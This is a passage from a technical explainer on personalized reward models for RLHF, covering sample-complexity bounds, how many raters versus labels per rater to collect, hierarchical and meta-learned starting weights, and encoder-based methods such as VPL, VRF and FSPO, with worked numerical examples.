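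This theorem also requires n to be at least of the order of d. Even the prolific raters studied by Eldagla and colleagues mostly gave a couple of hundred comparisons, so real preference data falls well short of this requirement. Pooling people is one way to get more labels per task. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) treats whole subpopulations as the tasks, with a shared linear layer and one output for each group. This approach requires knowing who belongs to which group, and it gives everyone in a group the same reward function.

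*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) partly closes the gap between theory for scores and theory for choices. It proves that the error falls in proportion to 1/n for nonlinear representations trained on comparisons with a log-likelihood loss, and it shows how to reuse the representation for a new person.

The slope of the logistic curve determines how errors in predicted choice probabilities translate into errors in estimated rewards. When the reward difference between two responses is near zero, a small change in it noticeably changes the choice probability. When a rater picks the same response 99% of the time, even a large change in the difference barely affects the probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps choices no more lopsided than 73 to 27, and converts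 errors in probability into errors in reward. By the same reasoning, a squared error in probability can correspond to a squared error in reward up to 26 times larger when reward differences reach 1, and over 20,000 times larger when they reach 5. (The paper's lemma has a factor of 2e, about 5, but its argument gives the square of that, about 30.) Very consistent raters' choices can therefore be easy to predict but reveal little about how strongly they feel.

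### PAL's guarantee for an unseen rater

Chen and colleagues adapted the framework of Maurer and colleagues to PAL, the model in which each rater has an ideal point. Their theorem covers a linear map into the space where the model measures distance, and it assumes that the compared items are spread uniformly over a sphere. The excess loss for an unseen rater is at most of the order of

√((d² + dK²)/m) + √(K/n₀)

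The number of answers needed from the new rater is proportional to K, regardless of the embedding's length. Once m exceeds d², each seen rater also needs to give only on the order of K answers. An earlier analysis without shared prototypes required on the order of d answers from each seen rater.

The first term contains d² because PAL has to learn a distance between texts, which takes a d × d matrix, whereas a weighted sum of K components takes only Kd numbers. With d = 2,000, d² is 4 million, so the number of earlier raters, m, would have to be far above 4 million. With the theorem's constants and a loss with slope at most 1, getting this term down to 0.1 requires about 130 billion raters. The second term, including its constant, is 3√(K/n₀), which is 0.95 for two prototypes and 20 answers, on a loss that can't exceed 1. PAL needed only about 20 answers in one of its experiments, which had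 planted tastes, so the useful part of the theorem is how the bound scales with K.

The table puts the bounds side by side, without constants and logarithms, for raters whose weights are spread as evenly as possible. (For Maurer and colleagues, the error is the square root of the sum.)

| Result | Type of answer | Error from the components | Error from the new weights | Labels required per seen rater |
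|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | Noiseless choices | K√(d/m) | √(K/n₀) | As many as the new rater gives |
| Du and colleagues | Scores | Kd/(mn) | K/n₀ | Well above d |
| *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* | Scores | K²d/(mn) | K/n₀ | A handful |
| *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* | Logistic choices | K²√(d/(mn)) + K√(K/n) | √(K/n₀) | At least of the order of d |
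| Chen and colleagues | Choices | √((d² + dK²)/m) | √(K/n₀) | As many as the new rater gives |

### More raters or more labels per rater?

Suppose a company can pay for 2,000 labels. Should it hire 20 people or 1,000? Barreto and colleagues address this with a bound that assumes nothing about components. Take any fixed model and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the allowed chance of failure), the model's average loss on the collected labels differs from its true average over the whole population by at most

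(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18 g m (V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is how much the loss varies across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is how much the raters' average losses differ. Only V_within is divided by n.

Take V_within = 0.05, V_between = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, so that g = 3.69. The bound is then:

| Raters (m) | Labels from each (n) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
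| 20 | 100 | 0.168 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.167 |

With 20 raters, going from 100 labels each to infinitely many improves the bound by only 0.001. Even with perfect knowledge of those 20 people, the company would not know whether they were typical. The bound is conservative, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. It is about ±0.063 for 20 raters with 100 labels each and ±0.013 for 1,000 raters with two each.

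This bound applies to a model chosen in advance, so it is most useful for deciding how many people to test a finished model on. For a model fitted to the same labels, Barreto and colleagues double the bound and replace g with a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models. If we count 12,000 parameters with 100 possible values each, the bound for 1,000 raters is above 70, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

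The linear theory seems to contradict the last row of the table because the two rest on different assumptions. In the bound of Du and colleagues, a fixed group of diverse raters is enough, and the component error goes to zero as each rater answers more questions. If everyone's reward is a combination of two components, exact knowledge of Ana's and Dev's reward functions determines both components, leaving only Chloe's two weights to estimate. Barreto and colleagues don't assume this structure, so the next person could be unlike anyone seen so far.

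Real populations probably fall in between, which is a reason to hire more people. If one person in a hundred cares about humor, a random sample of 20 raters has an 82% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes several.

Barreto and colleagues point out that their bound is smallest with one label per rater, but add that this may not be feasible. It would also be a bad way to learn components. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent to formality, while another population is split evenly between people who pick the formal response 88% of the time and people who pick the casual one as often. With one answer per person, both populations choose the formal response half the time, and no analysis can tell them apart. With two answers per person, a person's answers match 79% of the time in the second population but only 50% in the first. Personalization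 depends on that difference, so each rater has to answer at least twice, and preferably many more times.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies a related question about ranking AI models for users with different needs. Each sampled user compares the same two models on the same task several times, and the question is how many repeats are needed.

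The advice to collect one label per rater also ignores the labels needed for adaptation. To apply their bound to new raters, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, so each rater in the sample has to supply adaptation answers as well as the answers that count toward the loss. If each rater's 30 adaptation answers come out of the same 2,000 labels and the variances stay the same, 64 raters with one scored answer each give a bound of 0.111. The best split, 57 raters with five scored answers each, gives 0.088. So the company should still prefer many raters to many labels per rater, but each rater has to answer a few dozen questions.

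### How realistic are the assumptions?

The linear theorems assume a fixed embedding, whereas reward models usually also train the network that produces it. Both Du and colleagues and *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* have versions for neural networks that replace Kd with a measure of the network's complexity. These versions are hard to use. For example, the second paper's bound for deep networks, which covers numerical scores, includes the size of the final layer's weights raised to the sixth power. For a language model with billions of parameters, the theorems support splitting the error in two but provide no usable estimate of the component error.

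The assumption of logistic noise is also doubtful. The size of the weights can reflect how consistent a rater is, but it can't account for someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) discusses models that give each worker a reliability. One of these, Crowd-BT, in effect mixes two Bradley–Terry models, with rewards r and −r. If a rater follows r 90% of the time, their probability of picking the better response never exceeds 90%, however large the difference in reward. A plain logistic fit treats each slip on an easy question as strong evidence about the weights, so with only ten answers, a single slip can noticeably distort them.

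Most of the bounds in which all mn labels help also assume that every rater's comparisons come from the same distribution. This is rarely true for chatbot users, who write their own prompts. Du and colleagues relax the assumption in their linear theorem through the factor c. If the seen raters' comparisons have only a tenth of the variance of Chloe's in some direction, c is at most 0.1 and the component error can be ten times larger. If she asks about something on which their comparisons never differed, c is zero and the guarantee disappears. A system that picks informative questions for Chloe also breaks the assumption.

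Nobody's taste is exactly a combination of six components. One version of Du and colleagues' result replaces K with the intrinsic rank, which gives little weight to minor directions. If the seen raters' weights have three main directions with singular values 3, 2 and 1, and 20 minor ones with singular value 0.1, the intrinsic rank is about 4.5 instead of 23. In that version, however, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

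Forcing the model to have exactly K components leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) calculates how this error affects the quality of the resulting chatbot policy. Restricting everyone to a shared low-rank update greatly reduces the samples needed, but the guarantee then includes a fixed term, the fourth root of the average amount that the low-rank model leaves out per person. Fourth roots shrink slowly, so a leftover of 0.0001 per person still contributes 0.1.

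## Can earlier raters supply a better starting point?

The penalty used so far pulls Chloe's weights toward zero, which would mean she is indifferent to every quality of a response. Few people are like that. If most earlier raters prefer longer responses, the best guess before Chloe makes any comparisons is that she does too.

### Population weights plus a deviation

The simplest way to use this information is to split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

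w_h = w̄ + δ_h

Here w̄ stands for the population weights, which training fits to all seen raters together, and δ_h is the rater's deviation from them. Assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ in every direction. The most probable weights for Chloe, given her answers, then minimize

L(w) + (1/(2τ²)) ‖w − w̄‖²

This is the earlier penalized loss with β = 1/τ² and the penalty centered on w̄ instead of zero. Statisticians call the underlying model a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, because each person's weights come from a distribution whose mean and spread we also have to estimate.

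Suppose the population weights are (0, 1), meaning that people on average prefer longer responses and are neutral about formality, and τ = 1. Chloe's three answers now give (0.88, 0.76), compared with (0.82, 0.06) when the penalty pulled the weights toward zero. Her answers were mainly informative about formality, so her length weight stays near the population's. If two responses are equally formal and one is longer by 1, the predicted chance that she picks the longer one rises from 52% to 68%.

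This only helps if Chloe resembles the population. If she dislikes long answers, the new starting point is worse than starting at zero, and she'll have to answer more questions to correct it.

### How quickly the population's influence fades

For a single weight, the estimate has a simple form. Let ŵ be the estimate from the rater's own answers alone, and let V be its sampling variance, meaning how much it would vary if the rater answered a fresh set of similar questions. The population supplies information of 1/τ² and the answers supply 1/V. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate weights the two sources in proportion:

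ω ŵ + (1 − ω) w̄, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Each additional answer makes V smaller. If every pair differs by 1 on the component and the rater is close to undecided, an answer adds 1/4 to 1/V, so V is 4/n after n answers. The table gives ω, the share of the estimate that comes from the rater's own answers:

| Spread of raters (τ) | 3 answers | 10 answers | 30 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
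| 1 | 43% | 71% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 38% | 65% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

Ten answers are enough to outweigh the population weights when raters differ a lot. When raters differ little, the right estimate stays close to the population weights even after many answers, and a system that never asks questions does almost as well.

The spread τ has to be estimated from the seen raters. Their separately fitted weights vary both because the raters differ and because each estimate is noisy. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the weights across raters and uses the remainder as τ². If nothing remains, τ is zero and every rater gets the population value.

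Raj applies this to 1,394 PRISM participants, who also scored responses from 0 to 100. A shared reward model supplies the rewards, and each participant has a slope and an offset that convert rewards into that person's scores. The typical (root-mean-square) error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody. Fitting a separate conversion for each person reduced it to 23.7, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.3.

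These personal conversions don't help predict choices, though. A positive slope and an offset leave the order of the responses unchanged, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without them. Much of the improvement in predicting scores remained when Raj scrambled the rewards, because some people give higher scores than others.

### The same model in surveys and image generation

Market researchers use this model for the choice surveys described earlier and call it hierarchical Bayes. They usually also estimate how deviations on different attributes are correlated. Suppose people who like formality more than average also tend to like length more than average, with a correlation of 0.5, and the two weights vary equally across people. Evidence that raises the estimate of Chloe's formality weight by 0.6 then raises the estimate of her length weight by 0.3, even if none of her questions involved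 length.

Raj's method is empirical Bayes, which plugs in a single estimate each of w̄ and τ. A full Bayesian analysis would also treat these two as uncertain and average over their plausible values. With a thousand seen raters, the choice should make little difference.

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) use population weights plus personal deviations for image generation. They compress 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, into 50 components. They fit the weights to choices by 631 users in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of comparisons between generated images. They hold out 50 comparisons per user for testing. Among users with 31 to 60 training comparisons, accuracy was 77.1% with personal deviations and 69.3% with one weight vector for everyone.

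Personal weights gave a large gain on real choices, but the hierarchical model accounts for less of it than it might seem. Bai and colleagues compared the model with a version that fits a global weight vector first and then shrinks each user's weights toward it. Fitting everything jointly was better by 1.1 percentage points for users with 21 to 30 comparisons and by 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It made no difference for users with 11 to 20, who should have gained the most. The two smallest groups had only 66 and 55 users, so a one-point difference in them could easily be chance. Both versions shrink toward a shared vector, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of shrinkage.

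The strength of the penalty mattered more. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with a weak penalty and fell to 74.7% when the penalty was 33 times as strong. In the published formula, the best penalty corresponds to a τ of about 4, although the paper describes the deviations as having a standard deviation of 1. This is a good reason to estimate τ from data.

These users had more comparisons than anyone else in the dataset, and their choices helped fit the components, so the 77% doesn't measure how well the model would do for a new person. Eldagla and colleagues tested population weights plus deviations on unseen raters, with text, and found that adapting to five answers was 1.2 points worse than using the population weights alone.

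### Learning where to start

Population weights are the natural choice for a rater who will answer no questions, but the best starting point for adaptation could be different. Meta-learning looks for that point directly. During training, the system adapts to earlier raters as if they were new and adjusts the starting point so that the adapted weights predict well.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the best-known method, usually called MAML. It works with any model trained by gradient descent. To learn starting weights w₀ for raters, we divide each seen rater's comparisons into a support set and a query set and repeat these steps:

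1. Pick a batch of seen raters and give each of them the current starting weights.
2. Inner update: take one or a few gradient steps on each rater's support set. With one step, w_h = w₀ − α ∇L_support(w₀).
3. Measure the loss of w_h on the rater's query set, which the inner update didn't use.
4. Outer update: move w₀ in the direction that most reduces the total query loss.

A new rater needs only the inner update, with their adaptation comparisons as the support set.

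The outer update has to account for how a change in w₀ affects w_h. By the chain rule, each rater contributes the gradient

(I − αH) ∇L_query(w_h)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at w₀. For a whole neural network this is expensive, but for K weights it costs almost nothing.

A small example shows how MAML's starting point differs from the population weights. Suppose there is one weight, w, and each rater's loss is a parabola, (c/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the rater's best weight and c is how sharply the loss rises around it. Rater A has w* = 0 and c = 1, and rater B has w* = 3 and c = 0.2. Pooling their losses gives a weight of 0.5. With an inner step of size 0.5, MAML starts at 1.18. One step covers half the distance to A's best weight but only a tenth of the distance to B's, so MAML starts closer to B's best weight than pooling does. If all raters have the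 same c, or if the inner step is very small, MAML's starting point is the same as the pooled one.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) connects MAML to the hierarchical model. It shows that in linear regression, stopping after a fixed number of gradient steps gives exactly the most probable weights under a normal prior centered on the starting point. In the one-weight example, a single step of size α corresponds to τ² = α/(1 − αc), which is roughly α when the step is small. Taking small steps therefore has the same effect as assuming that raters differ little.

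For logistic regression the match is only approximate, but it can be close. One step of size 0.5 from (0, 1) on Chloe's three answers gives (0.68, 0.77), while the full hierarchical fit gives (0.88, 0.76).

Researchers used MAML to learn preferences well before anyone applied it to chatbots. *MeLU* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2019) treated each user of a recommender system as a task. According to the survey *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022), MeLU's inner update changes only the layers that estimate preferences, while the numbers that describe users and items change only in the outer update. On two datasets, MeLU's mean absolute error was at least 5.92% lower than that of two comparison models.

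In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) meta-learned a Bradley–Terry reward model across robot tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window, from comparisons between short segments of motion. After training on ten earlier tasks, the robot generally learned new ones with about a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method had used. A programmed reward function supplied the answers in that test, though they also trained robots with answers from real people.

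Their method returns to the meta-learned starting point and adapts again whenever new answers arrive. A version that kept training from its latest weights did worse but usually still beat the earlier method.

### Meta Reward Modeling

In January 2026, Cai and colleagues applied MAML to the weights on shared reward components and called the result Meta Reward Modeling. It uses two components, computed from the embeddings of a pretrained reward model. A tenth of each seen rater's training comparisons form the support set, and the rest form the query set.

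The inner update is one step that changes only the rater's two weights. The outer update changes both the starting weights and the components. Training therefore favors components that work well after one small adjustment to the weights, whereas the methods described earlier fit each seen rater's weights much more fully.

Ordinary MAML counts every rater's query loss equally, so a few people with unusual tastes have little influence. Meta Reward Modeling multiplies each rater's loss L_h by

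σ((L_h − t) / 0.5)

where t is the median loss in the batch. A batch has only two raters. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, t is 0.7, and the factors are 0.60 and 0.40. This is a mild emphasis on the rater who is harder to fit. A more extreme version, with the threshold set so that only the hardest tenth of raters lie above it, reduced accuracy both overall and for the worst-served raters.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, half of them unseen, and removed one part at a time. The table gives accuracy on unseen raters, averaged over 20 random splits:

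| Version | All unseen raters | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without the emphasis on hard raters | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of weighted components | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |

Emphasizing hard raters adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points for the worst-served tenth of raters. Results varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points between splits, so the benefit is small at best.

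Some raters will land in the bottom tenth through bad luck, so an accuracy of 37.9% there, though well below chance, doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts the opposite of these raters' preferences. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every rater, and each had ten test comparisons, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%. With 15 comparisons each, it would average about 43%.

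Numbers in this range are plausible for PRISM, because Raj extracted about 19 comparisons per participant and Cai and colleagues used half of each rater's data for testing. So the 37.9% is weak evidence that the model fails a particular group of people. A better test would use half of each rater's test comparisons to find the worst-served tenth of raters and the other half to measure the model's accuracy for them.

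### Does the gain come from adapting to the person?

Removing meta-learning lowered the score by 1.8 points, the largest drop in the table. Cai and colleagues conclude that the meta-learned starting point is essential for adapting to new people. However, the version without meta-learning trains each rater's weights independently and scores 63.1%, below the 64.2% of a non-personalized baseline. The 1.8-point drop may therefore come from overfitting each person's few answers, which a model that ignored those answers would also avoid.

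To separate the two explanations, we need to know how accurate the starting weights are on unseen raters before any adaptation. If that accuracy were already 64.9%, the inner update would not be improving it. Cai and colleagues don't report this number in their text or tables.

With the published settings, the weights probably barely move. On PRISM, the inner update is one step of the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Suppose the starting weights are (0.5, 0.5) and two responses differ by (1, 0.2) on the components. Adaptation changes the reward difference from 0.6 to somewhere between 0.5988 and 0.6012. The predicted choice can change only if the two components' contributions almost exactly cancel. Training could make the steps matter more by producing tiny starting weights and huge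 component scores, but Cai and colleagues don't describe this. With such small steps, MAML's starting point would also be practically the same as ordinary population weights.

Their test of different numbers of components also suggests that adaptation matters little. With one component, adaptation can change a predicted choice only by flipping the sign of the weight. Adding a second component helped only slightly, and adding more brought no noticeable gain.

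However, Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on unseen raters rose steadily as they supplied more examples per person. Accuracy would have stayed flat if the model had never left its starting point. They may have taken more than one step in that experiment, which their description of the method allows. My best guess is that adaptation helps modestly and the shared starting point and components help more, but we would need the missing figure to know.

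The same doubt arose about MAML itself. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with MAML and then froze every layer except the last during adaptation. With five examples per class, accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 61.0%, so most of the network hardly needed to adapt. The last layer still had to adapt because the output that stood for "dog" in one task could stand for "airplane" in the next. Preference data doesn't have this problem, because a higher reward means a preferred response for every rater. Starting weights can therefore predict well without any adaptation, and a good final score is weak evidence of how much the weights adapted.

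Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?* that, when properly tuned, older recommendation models without meta-learning did about as well on common benchmarks as newer meta-learned ones. They also object that adapting a large model separately to each of billions of users is impractical. That objection applies less to Meta Reward Modeling, because it stores only two numbers per person.

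Another way to check for real adaptation is to give the system the wrong person's data. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a method that learns a shared prompt for summarizing a user's history. On 200 held-out users per benchmark, the learned prompt did not significantly beat either the handwritten prompt it started from or a prompt trained on mismatched users and histories.

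Byrne and colleagues attribute this to a training score that doesn't differ between the right history and the wrong one. The evidence for that explanation is weaker. On one benchmark, the matched and mismatched scores differed by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 11.7, so there could still be a useful difference.

Their method adapts prompts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to reward weights, but the same control can be used there. Anyone with the Meta Reward Modeling code could run it by adapting to each unseen rater with a different rater's answers. If accuracy stayed near 64.9%, the gain would come from what raters have in common.

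## Can a trained network infer the weights in a single pass?

All the methods so far fit Chloe's weights after she answers, even if the fit is only one gradient step. Alternatively, we can train a network, called an encoder, to take a set of comparisons and return the weights directly. The encoder learns how answers relate to tastes from the raters in the training data, so a new rater needs one pass through it and no fitting. This is called amortized inference because training takes a lot of compute but happens only once, so that compute is shared across all later raters.

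The simplest encoder adds up the differences in component scores and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix A:

w = A Σᵢ dᵢ

Chloe's three differences add up to (2.5, 0). If A divides this sum by three, the estimate is (0.83, 0), close to the (0.82, 0.06) from the penalized fit. One gradient step from zero has the same form, with A = (α/2)I. Amortized inference learns A instead. Like MAML, it computes w from each seen rater's support set and checks it on that rater's query set.

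Summing the differences works less well when the number of answers changes. If Chloe answers each of her three questions ten times, always in the same way, the sum grows tenfold and the estimate becomes (8.3, 0). The penalized fit gives only (2.56, 0.44), because answers that the weights already predict well hardly change them. Averaging the differences has the opposite fault, since the estimate would stay at (0.83, 0) after any number of repeats. Real encoders still need some form of pooling, although they put neural networks before and after it.

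Pooling should also give the same result whatever the order of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of all Chloe's answers is a product with one factor per comparison, so order doesn't affect it. Sums and averages guarantee that the pooled result won't depend on order. So does self-attention, the operation that lets each item in a list draw information from the others, as long as nothing marks the items' positions.

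### Encoding a rater as a distribution

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a distribution over a rater's possible tastes. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), works as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the two embeddings in each comparison.
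3. A self-attention layer pools the comparisons and produces a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a vector z, which represents the rater.
4. The system draws z from this normal distribution, and a reward model scores new responses from their embeddings and z.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses the same kind of Gaussian encoder. It suggests giving the encoder the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, much like d above.

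If the reward model computed z · φ(x, y), then z would be the rater's weights. VPL uses a neural network instead, so z can affect the reward in more complicated ways. In the language experiments, z has 512 or 1,024 entries, and the encoder has to infer them from about eight comparisons, which carry at most eight bits. That may still be enough, because those experiments had only two or four types of simulated rater to tell apart.

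Training maximizes

E[log σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))] − β KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

where C is the set of encoded comparisons, q is the encoder's distribution over z, and p is a prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards good predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For one entry with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The approximate posterior we calculated from Chloe's three answers has a divergence of 0.40.

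The penalty also makes the distribution spread out. The prediction term alone is highest when q puts all its probability on the best z. If the encoder has to predict the same comparisons it was given, and the prediction term sums over them, β = 1 gives the usual Bayesian posterior. If the prediction term averages over n comparisons, the equivalent β is 1/n. The values in use are far smaller. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in one language experiment and to zero in the others. With β at zero, nothing in the objective rewards uncertainty, so σ is not a reliable error bar, even though the method is nominally Bayesian.

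Poddar and colleagues tested the encoder on careless answers by flipping some of the labels in C. VPL still beat the non-personalized baseline when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and longer sets of comparisons made it more accurate even with more noise. With half the labels wrong, the answers carried no information and VPL only matched the baseline.

However, the comparisons in C came from a fixed pool of 100 questions in the GPT-2 experiments and 16 in the Llama 2 experiments. An encoder can learn what each answer to 16 familiar questions implies without learning to interpret answers to new questions. Such an encoder would suit a service that gives every newcomer the same survey, but not one that has to learn from whatever Chloe asks.

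### Averaging the comparisons

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a type of network that learns to predict a whole function from a few of its values. Here the function is a rater's reward. One network turns each comparison into a vector, the model averages the vectors, and a second network converts the average into an embedding of the rater:

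z = h₂((1/n) Σᵢ h₁(yᵢ, yᵢ′))

The paper's version returns a single z rather than a distribution, so there is no divergence term. Each training step picks a seen rater, gives the encoder between 0 and 10 comparisons, and scores the predictions on 20 others. Varying the number of comparisons lets one model handle raters who have answered different numbers of questions, including none.

In a toy test, the responses are numbers between 0 and 1, and two equally common types of rater disagree about numbers above 0.5. The first column of results gives the model's accuracy. The second gives the accuracy of ideal inference, which follows from the rules of the test if the numbers are uniformly distributed:

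| Comparisons from the new rater | Neural-process model | Ideal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | Almost 100% |

The two types disagree on half of all pairs, and these raters make no mistakes, so one answer to such a pair reveals the type. Ideal inference stays at 75% accuracy only if it has seen no such pair, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ after n answers. The network took ten answers to reach the accuracy that ideal inference reaches with three. Some of this shortfall comes from errors in the reward function, since the model still gets almost 3% of choices wrong after ten answers. The rest is an amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using a general-purpose network instead of solving each rater's problem properly.

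The gap isn't inevitable. In a second toy test, where the network had to identify a rater's type from a single answer, Kobalczyk and colleagues found error rates close to the theoretical minimum. With real text and simulated raters, models identified new raters much less well when the two types disagreed on 50% of the training pairs than when they disagreed on 75% or 100%.

### Weights on shared components

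VPL and the neural-process model replace the weighted sum with a general network. Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) keeps the weighted sum and uses an encoder only to choose the weights.

The encoder first handles each comparison separately. It takes the average and the difference of the two responses' embeddings and returns a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, in a space of 64 dimensions. It then multiplies the Gaussians together. The product has the form of another Gaussian, with

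1/σ² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ²

The quantity 1/σᵢ² is the precision. Precisions add up, and each comparison counts in proportion to its own.

For example, in one dimension, one of Chloe's answers gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25, so its precision is 4. Another gives a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 1, so its precision is 1. The combined precision is 5, the variance is 1/5 = 0.2, and the mean is (4 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.6. A plain average of the means would be 0.3, but the first answer is more informative and gets more weight. The combined variance is also lower than that of either answer alone.

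If the second answer had also pointed to 0.8, the variance would still be 0.2. The combined spread depends only on the individual spreads, and the encoder computes each of those from one comparison, so contradictions between Chloe's answers can't increase σ. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM participants with ten comparisons each, and σ is higher for the one with more varied tastes. Because both gave the same number of comparisons, the difference must come from wider Gaussians for that participant's individual comparisons. Contradictions do affect the mean, which ends up between the tastes that the answers suggest.

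The next step converts the rater's Gaussian into weights. Each of the K reward components has a Gaussian of its own in the same space, which training adjusts. The encoder measures the squared Wasserstein distance from the rater to each component, which for Gaussians of this kind is

W²ₖ = (‖μ − μₖ‖² + ‖σ − σₖ‖²)/D

where D is the number of dimensions. A softmax then gives nearby components more weight: wₖ is proportional to exp(−W²ₖ/τ). As in LoRe, the weights are positive and sum to one.

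Suppose a formal component has mean 1, a casual component has mean −1, and both have standard deviation 0.5. Chloe's Gaussian has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.45, so its squared distance is 0.163 from the formal component and 2.563 from the casual one. With τ = 1, her weights are 0.92 and 0.08. With τ = 0.1, the other value Lee and colleagues tried, nearly all the weight goes to the formal component.

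Chloe's uncertainty, σ, doesn't affect these weights because the two components are equally wide, so σ adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out. If the widths differed, a larger σ would move weight toward the wider component, which wouldn't necessarily make the weights more even. The match therefore accounts for uncertainty only in a limited sense, and its result for a rater who has answered one question depends on what training happened to put in the wide components.

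The last part is the loss. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would use the weighted mean of the components' score differences, Δφₖ. VRF also computes their weighted variance,

s² = Σₖ wₖ(Δφₖ − m)², where m = Σₖ wₖ Δφₖ

and predicts the choice with probability σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where σ(·) is again the logistic function. If Chloe's weights are equal and the components' differences are 3 and −1, then m = 1 and s² = 4. The square root is 1.60, so the predicted probability falls from 73% to 65%. If all the weight were on one component with a difference of 1, it would stay at 73%. Large disagreements between components also shrink the gradient, so such comparisons influence training less.

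Someone who has answered a thousand questions and values two qualities equally gets the same discount as someone whose estimated weights are equal only because little is known about their taste. Still, the loss seems to help training. On PersonalLLM, a dataset whose simulated raters combine the scores of ten reward models, going back to the ordinary loss lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

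Training adds a divergence penalty with β = 0.001 and a term that pushes the components apart. The prior is a mixture of the K component Gaussians, so a rater with few answers should end up near a taste that earlier raters share. Replacing this prior with a standard normal distribution lowered the score on PersonalLLM by 3.6 points. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a plain average lowered scores by 0.4 points on PersonalLLM and by 0.7 on each of the two other datasets, so most of the benefit of VRF's design comes from what it learns about the population and little from weighting Chloe's answers by their precision.

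### Transformers that never output weights

A transformer can also predict Chloe's next choice directly from her earlier ones, without estimating her weights. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small transformer to an ordinary language model. Each example is one input that joins the embedding of a question and answer to the score that answer received. The examples attend to each other, and each new answer attends to the examples but not to other new answers. The transformer has no position markers, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

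Zhao and colleagues trained their network on opinion surveys rather than comparisons of chatbot responses. In most of their tests, it predicts how a demographic group or a country divides its answers. One test uses individuals instead, with 100 participants in each of 15 surveys and 12 of each person's 30 answers as examples. The method beat the alternatives in that test too. In the group tests, fitting a separate reward model to each group's 15 or 20 examples did worse than fine-tuning the language model on them, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. But those reward models started from full embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about fitting a handful of weights.

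Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, put the comparisons into a language model's prompt as text. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization. Training fine-tunes the model so that, given a few of a rater's choices, it becomes more likely to write the response that this rater prefers to a new prompt, and less likely to write the other one. There is no separate reward model. The implied reward of a response is

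r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x, C) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the fine-tuned model's probability of writing y after seeing the comparisons C, and π_ref is the original model's probability.

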